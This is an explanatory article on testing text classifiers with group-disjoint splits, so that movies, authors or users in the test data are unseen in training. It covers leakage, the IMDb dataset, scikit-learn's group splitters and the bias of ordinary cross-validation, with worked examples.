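# Testing text classifiers on unseen movies, authors and other groups

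## What does it mean to test a classifier on movies or authors it has never seen?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or ordinary email. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its score on texts that were not in its training data, but those texts may share a subject or an author with the training texts. For example, a classifier trained on twenty reviews of a film may have learned how reviewers tend to feel about that film, which would help it classify another review of the same film. To test a classifier on unseen movies or authors, researchers keep every review of certain movies, or every text by certain authors, out of training and score the classifier on those texts alone. This removes the advantage of familiar movies or authors.

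### Training, testing and the usual random split

The running example here is sentiment analysis of movie reviews. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define sentiment analysis as extracting the positive or negative orientation that a writer expresses toward some object. The simplest version has two labels, positive and negative. Movie reviews suit the task because reviewers often attach a star rating, so researchers don't have to label the reviews themselves.

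Most text classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect texts with known labels, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the classifier until it can predict a text's label. Naive Bayes, a simple method and one of the older ones, ignores word order and counts how often each word occurs under each label. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example with three negative training reviews (one is "just plain boring") and two positive ones ("very powerful" and "the most fun film of the summer"). The new text is "predictable with no fun". For each label, the method multiplies the share of training reviews with that label by the estimated probability of each word under it, after adding one to every word count so that no probability is zero. It skips "with", which never occurred in training. The scores are 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the classifier labels the text negative.

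The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million tweets, only 100 of which are about a certain company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate. Movie-review datasets mostly avoid this problem by having equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

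Nobody learns much from accuracy on the training examples themselves. A program that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly and predict nothing useful, as the user guide of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, explains. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts:

- **Training data**, from which the classifier learns.
- **Validation data**, on which developers compare settings and decide which version to keep. Jurafsky and Martin call this the development test set.
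- **Test data**, which developers hold back for a final score.

Developers need validation data because choosing among versions of a classifier is a kind of learning. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted the classifier to the test data, even if no test review was used in training. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten equal parts called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each fold has been used for testing once, and average the ten scores.

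People usually divide examples into training and test data with a random split, which assigns each example by chance. The scikit-learn library does this with a single command. A random split gives the two sides similar mixtures of long and short reviews and of angry and happy ones, but it also puts reviews of the same movies on both sides.

### Two ways to get a review right

Every review has properties besides its wording and its label, such as the movie it discusses, the person who wrote it and the site that published it. A property that the classifier is not meant to rely on is called a nuisance attribute. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019) write it as S, alongside X for the text and Y for the label. They used product reviews and treated the identity of the product as S. Their example of unwanted learning is a model that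 learns from Amazon's customers that *Star Wars* films are good, which may be true but doesn't help the model interpret the text of a review. Examples that share a value of S form a group, such as all reviews of one movie or all reviews by one author.

One classifier might learn that "superb" and "moving" tend to occur in positive reviews. Another might learn to recognize the names of films and characters, and to label reviews of a certain film positive because 18 of its 20 training reviews were. If opinion of that film holds steady, the second classifier will be right about nine times in ten on further reviews of it, even though it ignores the words that express the reviewer's judgment. It has no such information about a new film that wasn't in the training data, while the first classifier can still work much as before.

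Nothing built into a learning algorithm favors the first kind of knowledge. A small change to the textbook's miniature example shows why. Suppose that both positive training reviews were about one film and named its heroine, Ada, while no negative review did. A disappointed viewer of the same film writes "Ada predictable with no fun". The same arithmetic gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ for positive and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for negative, so the answer changes from "negative" to "positive". Naive Bayes treats the name exactly as it treats a word of praise, because both occurred in positive reviews.

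Real classifiers rely both on words that express an opinion and on names that merely tend to appear alongside one. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple word-based classifier on movie-review sentences and looked at which words carried the most weight. "Enjoyable", "masterpiece" and "spielberg" counted strongly toward positive. "Boring", "failure" and "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, counted strongly toward negative, and "seagal" weighed more than "failure". Wang and Culotta note that such cues often don't reduce measured accuracy, because the same associations hold in the training and test data. But the "spielberg" cue can mislead the classifier when Spielberg makes a bad film and reviewers criticize it.

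*Group knowledge* is what a model has learned about particular training groups and cannot use on new ones. Ada's name is group knowledge because it helps only with reviews of her film. *Transferable signal* is a pattern linking text to label that also holds in groups absent from training, as the word "superb" does. A pattern can transfer without being a good reason for the label. Spielberg's name, for example, appears in reviews of many films, so a classifier that relies on it may do well on a Spielberg film missing from its training data, provided that reviewers liked that one too.

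Researchers use a group-disjoint split to prevent a classifier from benefiting from knowledge of particular groups. They put all of a group's examples in just one of the training, validation and test sets. When the groups are films, the classifier has learned nothing from its labeled examples about the films reviewed in the test set.

### The Large Movie Review Dataset

In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan assembled one of the early collections of movie reviews for machine learning. To keep a few prolific reviewers from dominating it, they included fewer than 20 reviews per author for each sentiment, which left 2,053 reviews by 144 people. For their experiments, they drew 700 positive and 700 negative reviews and split them into three folds with balanced labels. They don't describe any step to keep all the reviews by one author, or of one film, in the same fold. With roughly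 ten reviews per author, most authors must have ended up in both the training and test data.

Pang and Lee released a larger set of 2,000 reviews in 2004, with ten ready-made random folds, and it became a common benchmark. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, extracted the title of the film behind each review. Of the 2,000 reviews, 1,299 shared their film with at least one other. These covered 406 films, and for 249 of them (61%), all the reviews had the same label. That is more than chance would produce, since with random labels two reviews of a film would match half the time, and three or more would all match less often. In the ready-made folds, about half of the test reviews had the same film and label as a review in the training data. Maas and colleagues warned that a learner could therefore do well by memorizing words unique to one film,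 such as character names or plot terms.

Their finding shows that a classifier could exploit films shared between the training and test sets, but not how much any classifier did, because they did not run the same classifier on the same reviews under both kinds of split. The accuracies they report don't answer this either. Their best model scored 88.90% on the old set and 88.89% on their new one, where training and test films differ. But the new set also had 25,000 training reviews, compared with 1,800 in the old one, and the extra data could easily have hidden a drop in accuracy caused by testing on unseen films.

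The new set was Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, often called the IMDb dataset because its reviews come from the Internet Movie Database. It has 25,000 labeled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each half positive and half negative, plus 50,000 unlabeled ones. A review counts as negative if the reviewer rated the film 4 out of 10 or lower, and as positive if the rating was 7 or higher. The labeled sets leave out reviews with ratings in between, which makes the task easier than classifying reviews with any rating.

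The collection also includes no more than 30 reviews of any film, and no film appears in both the training and the test set. Because of the cap, each set must cover at least 834 films.

The dataset caps the number of reviews per film because some films attract far more reviews than others, and reviews of one film tend to have correlated ratings, according to the notes released with the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*. Without a cap, a few popular films could fill much of the collection with reviews that largely agree, and a classifier's score would depend heavily on how it handled those films. Maas and colleagues kept the training and test films separate to limit how far a classifier can rely on memorizing "idiosyncratic word–class associations" and so to focus attention on genuine features of sentiment.

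Only putting different films in the training and test sets keeps a classifier from using a film's remembered reputation at test time. The cap of thirty reviews per film would not prevent this, because dividing thirty reviews at random would still leave enough in training for the classifier to learn the film's reputation. Balancing the labels would not prevent it either, because the balance holds only across each set as a whole, and one film's reviews may still be nearly all positive.

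The dataset became the de facto standard for the task, according to *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey which reports that accuracy rose from 86–91% with older word-vector methods to 94–97% with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers do not always use the dataset as its makers intended. A popular copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle pools all 50,000 labeled reviews, and each entry contains only a review and its label. In *A Comparative Analysis of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches*, Safitri, Agustin and colleagues (2026) split this copy at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the two sets no longer cover separate films. If a film has ten reviews and one is in the test set, at least one of the others is almost certainly in the training set. Their best classifier reached 85.3%, below the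 87.8% that Maas and colleagues got from plain word features on unseen films. A random split therefore does not guarantee a higher score than another team's test on unseen films, because the two teams prepared their texts differently and such choices can outweigh the effect of the split. A report that gives only "accuracy on IMDb" does not show which kind of test was used.

Keeping the original division isn't complete protection either. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) uses the official training and test sets, but it checks accuracy on the test set after each of 200 passes through the training data and reports the highest value, with no separate validation set. The test films stay out of training but still influence which version of the classifier is reported. The official release contains no validation set, so anyone who wants one has to make it and decide again whether to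 keep each film's reviews together.

### From a precaution to a measurement

Maas and colleagues claimed only that their design reduces what a classifier can gain from memorizing films. Bouvier and colleagues proposed that testing on values of S absent from training assesses "the amount of generic knowledge learned by the model", and gave a test set of unseen movies as an example. They turned this proposal into a metric called generalization onto unknown. The claim that accuracy on unseen groups measures generic knowledge is stronger than that of Maas and colleagues, because preventing a classifier from scoring well in one undesirable way does not by itself show how it scored well instead.

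It also presupposes that someone has chosen the right S, which cannot be determined from the data. A film studio that wants to gauge reactions to next month's release needs a classifier that works without knowing the film's reputation, so the movie is a nuisance attribute. A website labeling further reviews of films already in its catalog may benefit from a classifier that has learned how viewers received each one. In authorship attribution, the task of identifying who wrote a text, the author is the label, and the film under review may be the nuisance attribute.

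## How do you split data so that no group is in both training and test sets?

Developers can assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets with a few lines of code, but defining the groups and choosing the order in which to split, cut and copy the texts take more thought.

### The procedure

1. Choose the nuisance attribute, such as the movie.
2. Give every example a group identifier, such as the movie's catalog number.
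3. Assign each identifier to training, validation or test data, and let every example follow its identifier.
4. Check that no identifier occurs in two of the three sets.
5. Only then cut long texts into pieces, or make altered copies of training texts.

Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, followed this order in a study of authorship attribution in Romanian. Their classifiers choose among ten authors by the frequency and position of individual characters. Because the author is the label, every author has to appear in training, so they kept each source text, rather than each author, in a single set. Some works came in several files. A script took the author and title from each file name and dropped any ending that marked a part, so all parts of a work got the same identifier and 400 files became 392 groups. If the script had used full file names, one part of a work could have gone into training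 and another into the test set.

Identifiers can merge different groups or split one group in two. Several films share the title *A Star Is Born*, so grouping by title merges them. That makes the groups larger than necessary but leaks nothing between the training and test sets. A film listed under both an English and a French title becomes two groups, and a random draw may then put one in training and the other in the test set. Merging is therefore safer when it is unclear whether two entries belong to the same group.

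The check in step 4 covers three pairs of sets. If G stands for the identifiers in each part of the data, then

G_train ∩ G_val = ∅,  G_train ∩ G_test = ∅,  G_val ∩ G_test = ∅,

where ∩ picks out the identifiers that two sets share and ∅ is the empty set. The check catches coding errors but not bad identifiers. Avram and Ţurcaş therefore compared the texts as well. One held-out work by Eminescu scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to a training work of his with a different title.

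Cutting texts into pieces is the last step, because pieces of one text resemble each other even more than two reviews of one movie do. If a developer cuts reviews into paragraphs and then shuffles the paragraphs, the classifier trains on some paragraphs of a review and is tested on others. In the Romanian study, Avram and Ţurcaş put each piece in the same set as its source text and averaged the pieces' scores so that each work counted once in the final accuracy.

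Segmenting or duplicating texts before splitting the data can change a result a great deal. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Hammad and Rababah, who first cut social-media posts into segments and duplicated examples of rare labels before splitting. When they instead split by original post and duplicated only training examples, macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67. (F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it assigns a label with how many of the texts with that label it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over labels.) Because they changed how they handled both segments and duplicates, the drop can't be attributed to the segments alone.

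### Validation data need their own groups

Developers can pick the wrong version of a classifier if the validation reviews cover the same movies as the training reviews. Suppose one version has memorized many character names and gets 90% on further reviews of familiar movies but 80% on unseen ones. Another version relies less on rare words and gets 87% and 84%. With familiar movies in the validation set, the developer keeps the first version and reports 80% on the test set. That figure is a valid estimate for unseen movies, since the test movies were unseen, but the rejected version would have scored 84%.

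If the validation and test sets share movies, the test score comes out too high, much as if the developer had tuned on the test data. The check above therefore compares all three pairs of sets. The same check is needed when developers use validation data only to decide when to stop training.

Cross-validation within the training data can replace a separate validation set. Avram and Ţurcaş set aside 58 of their 392 source texts for the final test. They chose their settings by grouped five-fold cross-validation on the other 334, retrained on all 334, and tested the model once on the 58.

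Developers who also want to use cross-validation for the final score need one grouped splitter in the outer loop and another in the search for settings. scikit-learn's *SLEP006*, a design proposal for the library, describes this pattern. Passing group identifiers through nested tools requires a feature called metadata routing, which was still experimental in August 2026, as Senger explained on the scikit-learn blog. Developers can avoid the feature by writing the outer loop by hand.

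### Tools for assigning groups

In scikit-learn, developers pass the group identifiers to a splitting tool through the `groups` argument. The familiar `train_test_split` command cannot account for groups, according to scikit-learn's user guide. The cross-validation helper also ignores groups if the developer gives it only a number of folds, because it then uses ordinary folds.

To make a single held-out set, you can use `GroupShuffleSplit`, which draws groups at random. It holds out a share of the groups, not the examples, so a fifth of the movies may contain far more or far less than a fifth of the reviews. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the shares by number of posts instead. In its benchmark, a classifier predicts whether readers found an answer helpful on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The paper divides the posts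 6:1:3 among training, validation and test data and keeps each user in only one part.

`GroupKFold` builds the folds for cross-validation out of whole groups. By default, it tries to give the folds equal numbers of examples. If the developer turns on shuffling, it gives the folds equal numbers of groups instead, regardless of group size.

`LeaveOneGroupOut` uses each group in turn as the test set. This works well for a handful of large groups, such as five news outlets or ten years of newspaper articles, but badly for the *Large Movie Review Dataset*. Its training set covers at least 834 films, so a developer would have to train at least 834 classifiers and test each on 30 reviews or fewer. `LeavePGroupsOut` holds out every possible combination of P groups, which for 834 films and P = 2 means 347,361 training runs. `GroupShuffleSplit` is the practical substitute because it holds out only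 a sample of these combinations.

Unlike these tools, `StratifiedGroupKFold` uses the labels. It tries to give every fold a similar mix of labels without splitting any group.

### Eight movies in three folds

A small example shows how far that can succeed. Take sixty reviews of eight movies, half of them positive.

| Movie | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 12 |
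| C | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without shuffling, `GroupKFold` takes the movies in order from most reviews to fewest and puts each into the fold with the fewest reviews so far, as scikit-learn's source code shows. Movie A goes to fold 1, B to fold 2 and C to fold 3. Fold 3 is now the smallest, with nine reviews, so D joins it, making 17. E then goes to fold 2, making 18. F goes to fold 1, G to fold 3 and H to fold 2, which brings each fold to 20 reviews.

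The folds are exactly equal in size, but 80% of the reviews in fold 1 are positive, compared with 30% in fold 2 and 40% in fold 3. A classifier could ignore the text and give every review the more common label in its training data. When fold 1 is the test fold, the other two folds are mostly negative, so this classifier labels every review negative and its accuracy is 20%. Its accuracy is 30% on fold 2 and 40% on fold 3, so it averages 30%, although guessing on balanced data should give about 50%.

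`StratifiedGroupKFold` starts with the movies whose positive and negative counts differ most, here A and then B. It puts each movie in turn into the fold that makes the counts of both labels most even across folds. A and B go to different folds because putting them together would leave the other two folds empty. Then D and E go to fold 3, C joins B, G joins A, and F and H go to fold 3.

| Assignment | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 |
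|---|---|---|---|
| `GroupKFold` | A, F: 20 reviews, 80% positive | B, E, H: 20 reviews, 30% positive | C, D, G: 20 reviews, 40% positive |
| `StratifiedGroupKFold` | A, G: 19 reviews, 79% positive | B, C: 21 reviews, 29% positive | D, E, F, H: 20 reviews, 45% positive |
| By hand | A, B: 28 reviews, 54% positive | D, E, H: 16 reviews, 44% positive | C, F, G: 16 reviews, 50% positive |

The stratified tool hardly improves on the plain one here. It never changes an assignment once made, so it can't find the split that puts A and B, one loved and one hated, in the same fold, where they cancel out. The assignment by hand is more balanced, even by the tool's own measure. scikit-learn's documentation warns that the method can produce imbalanced folds when perfect balance is possible.

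Perfect balance is impossible here. Three folds of equal size with the same number of positive reviews would have ten positive reviews each, but movie A alone has fourteen. Folds of different sizes could each be exactly half positive, but the fold with A would also have to include at least B, D and E, for a total of 42 of the 60 reviews.

A developer with such data can accept the imbalance and report the share of each label next to the accuracy, or discard some reviews of A. The cap of 30 reviews per film in the *Large Movie Review Dataset* also helps here, because no film has enough reviews to unbalance a fold of several thousand.

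### Altered copies must follow their original

When a label is rare, developers often create more examples of it by altering existing texts (augmentation), for instance by swapping in synonyms or deleting random words. If an altered copy is in the test set and its original is in the training set, the copy is very easy to classify.

Boulila and colleagues counted how often this happens under a random split. They had 262,276 Reddit posts labeled for anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation, and 113,081 of these were augmented copies. Schizophrenia was the most extreme case, with 500 original posts and 34,500 copies. After a random 80/10/10 split, 50.2% of the test records traced back to the same original post as some training record. For schizophrenia, the share was 100%. A classifier could have recognized these records, but the count doesn't show how many it got right for that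 reason.

A common safeguard is to remove near-duplicates after splitting. Boulila and colleagues tried a standard method that compares runs of five words, and it flagged 29.1% of the test records. Of the records it did not flag, 30.0% still had a related record in the training data, because changing a few more words is enough for the method to miss a copy.

They therefore split the 149,195 original posts first and put each copy in the same set as its original. They then discarded the copies in the validation and test sets, about 34,000 in all. This shrank the schizophrenia test set from 3,500 records to 75, but the loss is smaller than it looks because the 3,500 records could have represented at most 500 different posts.

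### Data without identifiers

The file that Boulila and colleagues used marked which records were copies but not which post each came from, so they matched every copy to the most similar original with the same label. The median similarity was above 0.98 out of 1, though where several originals were nearly identical, the method may have picked the wrong one. They couldn't group posts by author or discussion thread, because the file, merged from five public collections, had kept no author names or source identifiers. One person's posts may therefore still be in both their training and test sets. Anyone who merges datasets can avoid this problem by keeping the identifiers, even if the classifier won't use them.

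The text itself can sometimes serve as the group identifier. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) studies the classification of purchase records into categories of goods. Organizations buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split, about 61% of test rows had the same item text as a training row in both collections studied. Grouping rows by item text, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces, reduced this to zero.

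Developers can use clustering to group texts that are similar but not identical. One way is to link every two texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treat all texts joined by a chain of links as one group. This keeps any two linked texts from being split between the training and test sets. The threshold is hard to set. If it is too low, chains of slightly similar texts may join most of the dataset into one group that cannot be divided. If it is too high, related texts stay in separate groups and can still end up in both sets.

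Faster clustering methods don't always guarantee separation. *Refnd* (2026) gives an example from biochemistry, predicting how strongly a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) acts against microbes. A split based on the clustering tool MMseqs2 separated similar sequences better than a random split did, but it did not fully enforce the intended limit on similarity. The choice of split also affected how the two models compared. Under a random split, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the measured values, against 0.60 for a simple linear model. Under a stricter split, both correlations fell to about 0.51.

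### When each example is a pair

In authorship verification, a classifier decides whether the same person wrote two texts, so an example can belong to two authors' groups. If one example pairs Ann with Ben and another pairs Ben with Carla, all three authors must go in the same set. Chains of such pairs can force much of the dataset into one set.

*Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (Brad, Manolache and colleagues, 2021) splits a collection of about 275,000 pairs of fan fiction stories in five ways. Each story has an author and a fandom, the fictional world it borrows, such as *Harry Potter* or *Star Wars*. The splits range from one in which most test authors and fandoms also appear in the training set to one in which none do.

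Brad and colleagues found it too difficult to separate the existing pairs strictly by author. They made sure that no author who wrote a same-author test pair appears in a same-author training pair, but they allowed a few authors in the different-author pairs (under 5%) to appear in both training and test sets. To separate the fandoms, they dropped every training pair in which either story came from a held-out fandom, which removed about 110,000 pairs and left about 134,000.

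The hardest split, where both the authors and the fandoms in the test set are unseen, replaced the original pairs with new ones drawn from the stories, which brought the training set back to about 248,000 pairs. As with chunks and copies, splitting the authors first ensures that a pair drawn within one side can't include an author from the other.

Brad and colleagues also argue that validation sets with unseen authors or fandoms helped them choose models that generalize, but their evidence is only suggestive. In the sentences they show, a model trained and selected on the unseen-fandom split gives less weight to characters' names than a model from the familiar split. The two models differed in training data as well as validation data, so the choice of validation set may not explain the difference.

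### Which level of grouping?

If a developer holds out one *Star Wars* film and trains on the others, the training reviews still mention Luke Skywalker, and the classifier may learn how reviewers feel about the series. Grouping by franchise prevents this and also keeps all reviews of each film on the same side of the split. However, it produces fewer and larger groups, which are harder to balance.

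Whether to hold out single films or whole franchises depends on what will be new when people use the classifier. A studio about to release a sequel has reviews of the earlier films that the classifier can fairly learn from, so it should hold out single films. A studio launching an original story has no such reviews, so it should hold out whole franchises.

Online authors similarly belong to communities, but holding out a whole community may not be possible. In the mental-health data of Boulila and colleagues, most posts got their labels from the forum they appeared in, so holding out the schizophrenia forum would remove most examples of that label from training. Splitting by author is more workable for such data. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) keeps each author's posts in a single set because a model may otherwise learn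 to recognize users instead of signs of the condition, and notes that researchers in the field still don't do this consistently.

Other attributes cross instead of nesting. On Stack Exchange, one question attracts answers from many users, and each user may answer many questions. Shao and colleagues split such data by user. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses models to predict which answers, stories or jokes people prefer, and splits its data by context, such as the question or writing prompt. Both choices are sensible, but splitting by user can leave answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, and splitting by question can leave the same user's answers in both.

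Separating both movies and reviewers leaves much of the data unused. Suppose a developer holds out 20% of the movies and, independently, 20% of the reviewers, and each reviewer's reviews are spread evenly over the movies. The test set contains only the 4% of reviews by a held-out reviewer about a held-out movie. Training can use the 64% in which neither is held out. The developer has to leave the remaining 32% out of both sets because they pair a held-out reviewer with a movie used in training, or the reverse.

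## Why does a random split reward memory of the group, and when is it still the right test?

A random split rewards a classifier for remembering how reviewers felt about each movie. The score is too high if people will use the classifier on new movies, but fair if they will use it on more reviews of the same movies.

### A worked example

Suppose reviewers loved half the movies in a dataset, giving each one 90% positive reviews, and hated the other half, giving each one 10% positive reviews. These percentages are the movies' *group base rates*. Suppose also that a review's wording alone points to the right label 75% of the time, for both positive and negative reviews of any movie.

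We can compare three classifiers. The first uses only the identity of the movie being reviewed, and predicts the label that was more common for that movie in training. The second uses only the wording of the review. The third combines both cues optimally.

On a random split, the movie-only classifier scores 90% and the wording-only classifier 75%. The classifier with both cues also scores 90%, because adding the wording never changes the movie-only classifier's answer. Among 100 reviews of a loved movie, 90 are positive and 10 are negative. On average, the wording seems negative in 30 of them, of which 22.5 are actually positive and 7.5 are negative, so "positive" is still the better guess for those 30.

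On unseen movies, half of them loved and half hated, the movie-only classifier scores 50%, no better than chance. The classifier with both cues can still use the wording and scores 75%, although the two tied on the random split. The wording-only classifier also scores 75%, but a developer who relied on the random split would have rejected it.

If the base rates are 70% and 30% instead, the wording seems negative in 40 of 100 reviews of a loved movie. Of those 40, 17.5 are positive and 22.5 are negative, so "negative" is now the better guess. The best guess therefore always follows the wording, and remembering the movie adds no accuracy.

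| Classifier | 90/10, random split | 90/10, unseen movies | 70/30, random split | 70/30, unseen movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie only | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Wording only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Both cues | 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Because real reviews vary in clarity, memory can help even when wording is the stronger cue on average. Suppose that wording is right 95% of the time in the clear half of the reviews and 55% of the time in the vague half, so the average is still 75%. With base rates of 70% and 30%, the best classifier uses the wording of clear reviews and the movie's reputation for vague ones. It scores 82.5% on a random split and 75% on unseen movies.

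These classifiers use exact base rates, but rough estimates work nearly as well. With base rates of 90% and 10%, a classifier that copies the label of a single training review for each movie is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Taking the majority label from three training reviews per movie raises this to about 88%.

Repeating the random split doesn't expose the problem, because a hundred random splits of this dataset would all give the movie-only classifier about 90%. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make the same point about medical recordings. Repetition makes the estimate more stable, but the model is still being tested on patients it saw in training.

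### Four people and their walking speed

Researchers who want to diagnose disease from phones and wearable sensors face the same choice, with patients in place of movies. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) compare a record-wise split, which assigns each measurement at random, with a subject-wise split, which keeps all of a person's measurements on the same side of the split.

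They illustrate the difference with four imaginary people, each walking at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten measurements, and a classifier has to tell from the speed whether a person has the disease.

Under the record-wise split, the classifier has already seen other measurements of the person it is tested on. Everyone who walked at 0.4 meters per second in training was healthy, so the classifier labels the next measurement at that speed "healthy". It scores 100%. Under the subject-wise split, it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy drops to roughly 50%.

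The 50% is only a rough figure, because four people are too few for any split to give a reliable estimate. For example, a classifier that copied the diagnosis of whichever other person walked at the most similar speed would get all four wrong. But the record-wise score would be 100% for any four different speeds, even if speed had nothing to do with the disease.

Saeb and colleagues also tested both splits on real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs. A classifier had to recognize the activity from the phone's motion sensors. Its error rate was about 2% under the record-wise split. Under the subject-wise split it was 9% with two folds and about 7% with thirty.

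This gap probably arose because the classifier had learned how particular people walk or sit. Everyone performed all six activities, so recognizing a person wouldn't by itself reveal what that person was doing, and the gap can't come from base rates like those of the movies. Movie reviews could offer a similar advantage if, say, "dark" were praise in reviews of one series and a complaint in reviews of another. A classifier can therefore learn what a word means for a particular movie, as well as how often reviewers liked that movie.

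Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies in this field and found that 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 studies with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13% with subject-wise splits. Those studies covered different diseases and sensors, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

### A formula for the bias

Statisticians often describe grouped data with a *random-intercept model*:

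y = f(x) + δ + ε

For movie reviews, y could be the star rating, and f(x) would be the part of the rating that can be predicted from the text x in the same way for every movie. The group effect δ raises or lowers all ratings of one movie by the same amount, and ε is noise that differs from review to review. The model treats each movie's δ as a random draw, hence the name.

With two labels, f(x) + δ determines the probability that a review is positive instead of its rating. The worked example fits this form if f(x) + δ is the log odds of a positive review. Base rates of 90% and 10% then give δ = ±2.2, base rates of 70% and 30% give δ = ±0.85, and wording that is right 75% of the time gives f(x) = ±1.1. When f(x) and δ have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the predicted label.

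Each new movie has its own δ, which nobody can estimate until some of that movie's reviews have labels. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) notes that without outcomes from a new medical center, no model can predict how that center will deviate from the rest. Modeling the groups during training can still help, because it can improve the estimate of f(x), the part that carries over to new groups.

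*Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) works out how far ordinary cross-validation, with random folds, misjudges a model's error when the model is used on groups other than those in the data. It builds on *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2020), which did the same for numerical predictions.

To see how the formula works, write a positive label as 1 and a negative one as 0. Let y be the true label and ŷ the classifier's answer. A wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, which is the same as

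loss = ŷ − (2ŷ − 1) · y.

The average loss is the error rate. Cross-validation gives its average over held-out reviews from the dataset, while the developer wants to know the average over reviews that the classifier will meet in use. Suppose that positive reviews are equally common in both cases, and that the classifier answers "positive" equally often in both. The first ŷ in the formula then adds the same amount to both averages, so only the product can make them differ. The error in use minus the cross-validated error is

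w = Cov(2ŷ − 1, y) in cross-validation − Cov(2ŷ − 1, y) in use.

Cov stands for covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is above zero if the classifier tends to answer "positive" when the label is positive.

In the worked example, with base rates of 90% and 10%, the movie-only classifier has a covariance of 0.40 on familiar movies and 0 on new ones. Adding w = 0.40 to its 10% error under ordinary cross-validation gives 50%, its error on new movies. The classifier with both cues has a covariance of 0.40 on familiar movies and 0.25 on new ones, because the wording still helps. Its error rises by 15 points, from 10% to 25%.

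Yuval and Rosset then compute both covariances with the texts held fixed, which removes whatever the wording predicts and leaves only the covariance that comes from a test review sharing its δ with training reviews. If the test movie is new, its δ is independent of everything in the training data, so the covariance when the model is used is exactly zero. The covariance in cross-validation remains, and all of it is bias. If the test reviews are about the same movies as the training reviews, the two covariances are equal and the bias disappears.

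This last step assumes that texts are drawn independently from one distribution. Movie reviews are not, because reviews of the same movie mention the same characters, and reviews of a new movie mention different ones. For a text classifier, the formula would therefore be more useful for explaining the bias than for correcting it.

Developers who want to correct it can keep their random folds and add an estimate of w to the result. Yuval and Rosset estimate w by simulating new labels from a fitted model many times and retraining the classifier each time. This takes a lot of computation, but they also offer faster approximations. Holding out whole movies is simpler and doesn't require a model of how the labels arise.

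Rabinowicz and Rosset point out that holding out one group at a time can also give an inaccurate estimate if some groups are much larger than others or if groups contain different kinds of cases.

### When ordinary cross-validation is unbiased

Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that, apart from the small effect of training on slightly less data, ordinary cross-validation is unbiased if each held-out case relates to the remaining data as a future case will relate to the training data. Formally, the joint distribution of held-out and remaining data must equal that of future and training data. Yuval and Rosset show that this condition is sufficient for any way of scoring the errors.

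Ordinary cross-validation can be suitable even when data are correlated within groups, and Rabinowicz and Rosset criticize the common view that it never is. If future cases come from the same groups as the training data, the training data will be as informative about them as about the held-out cases, so the cross-validation estimate needs no correction for the correlation.

The statistician Aki Vehtari gives two examples in *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018). Researchers with data on students from several schools should hold out whole schools if they want to make predictions for a new school. Pollsters with data from every US state will meet new people but no new states, so they can sensibly hold out individual answers.

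When future cases come from new groups, the size of the bias depends on the data. Karim and Hossain (2026), in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, simulated populations divided into clusters, such as the neighborhoods in a health survey. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The more alike people within a cluster were, the more random folds overestimated the AUC for new clusters. They measured this likeness by the share of variation in a simple model's predictions that lay between clusters. The overestimate was negligible at a share of 0.1 but rose to 0.011 at 0.39 and 0.024 at 0.62.

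In the simulation, the overestimate disappeared when clusters had different base rates but the predictors gave no information about the cluster. It was also negligible when people in a cluster had similar predictors but the clusters had no effect of their own on the outcome. Memory of groups therefore inflates the score only if the groups differ in their outcomes and the classifier can detect those differences from its input.

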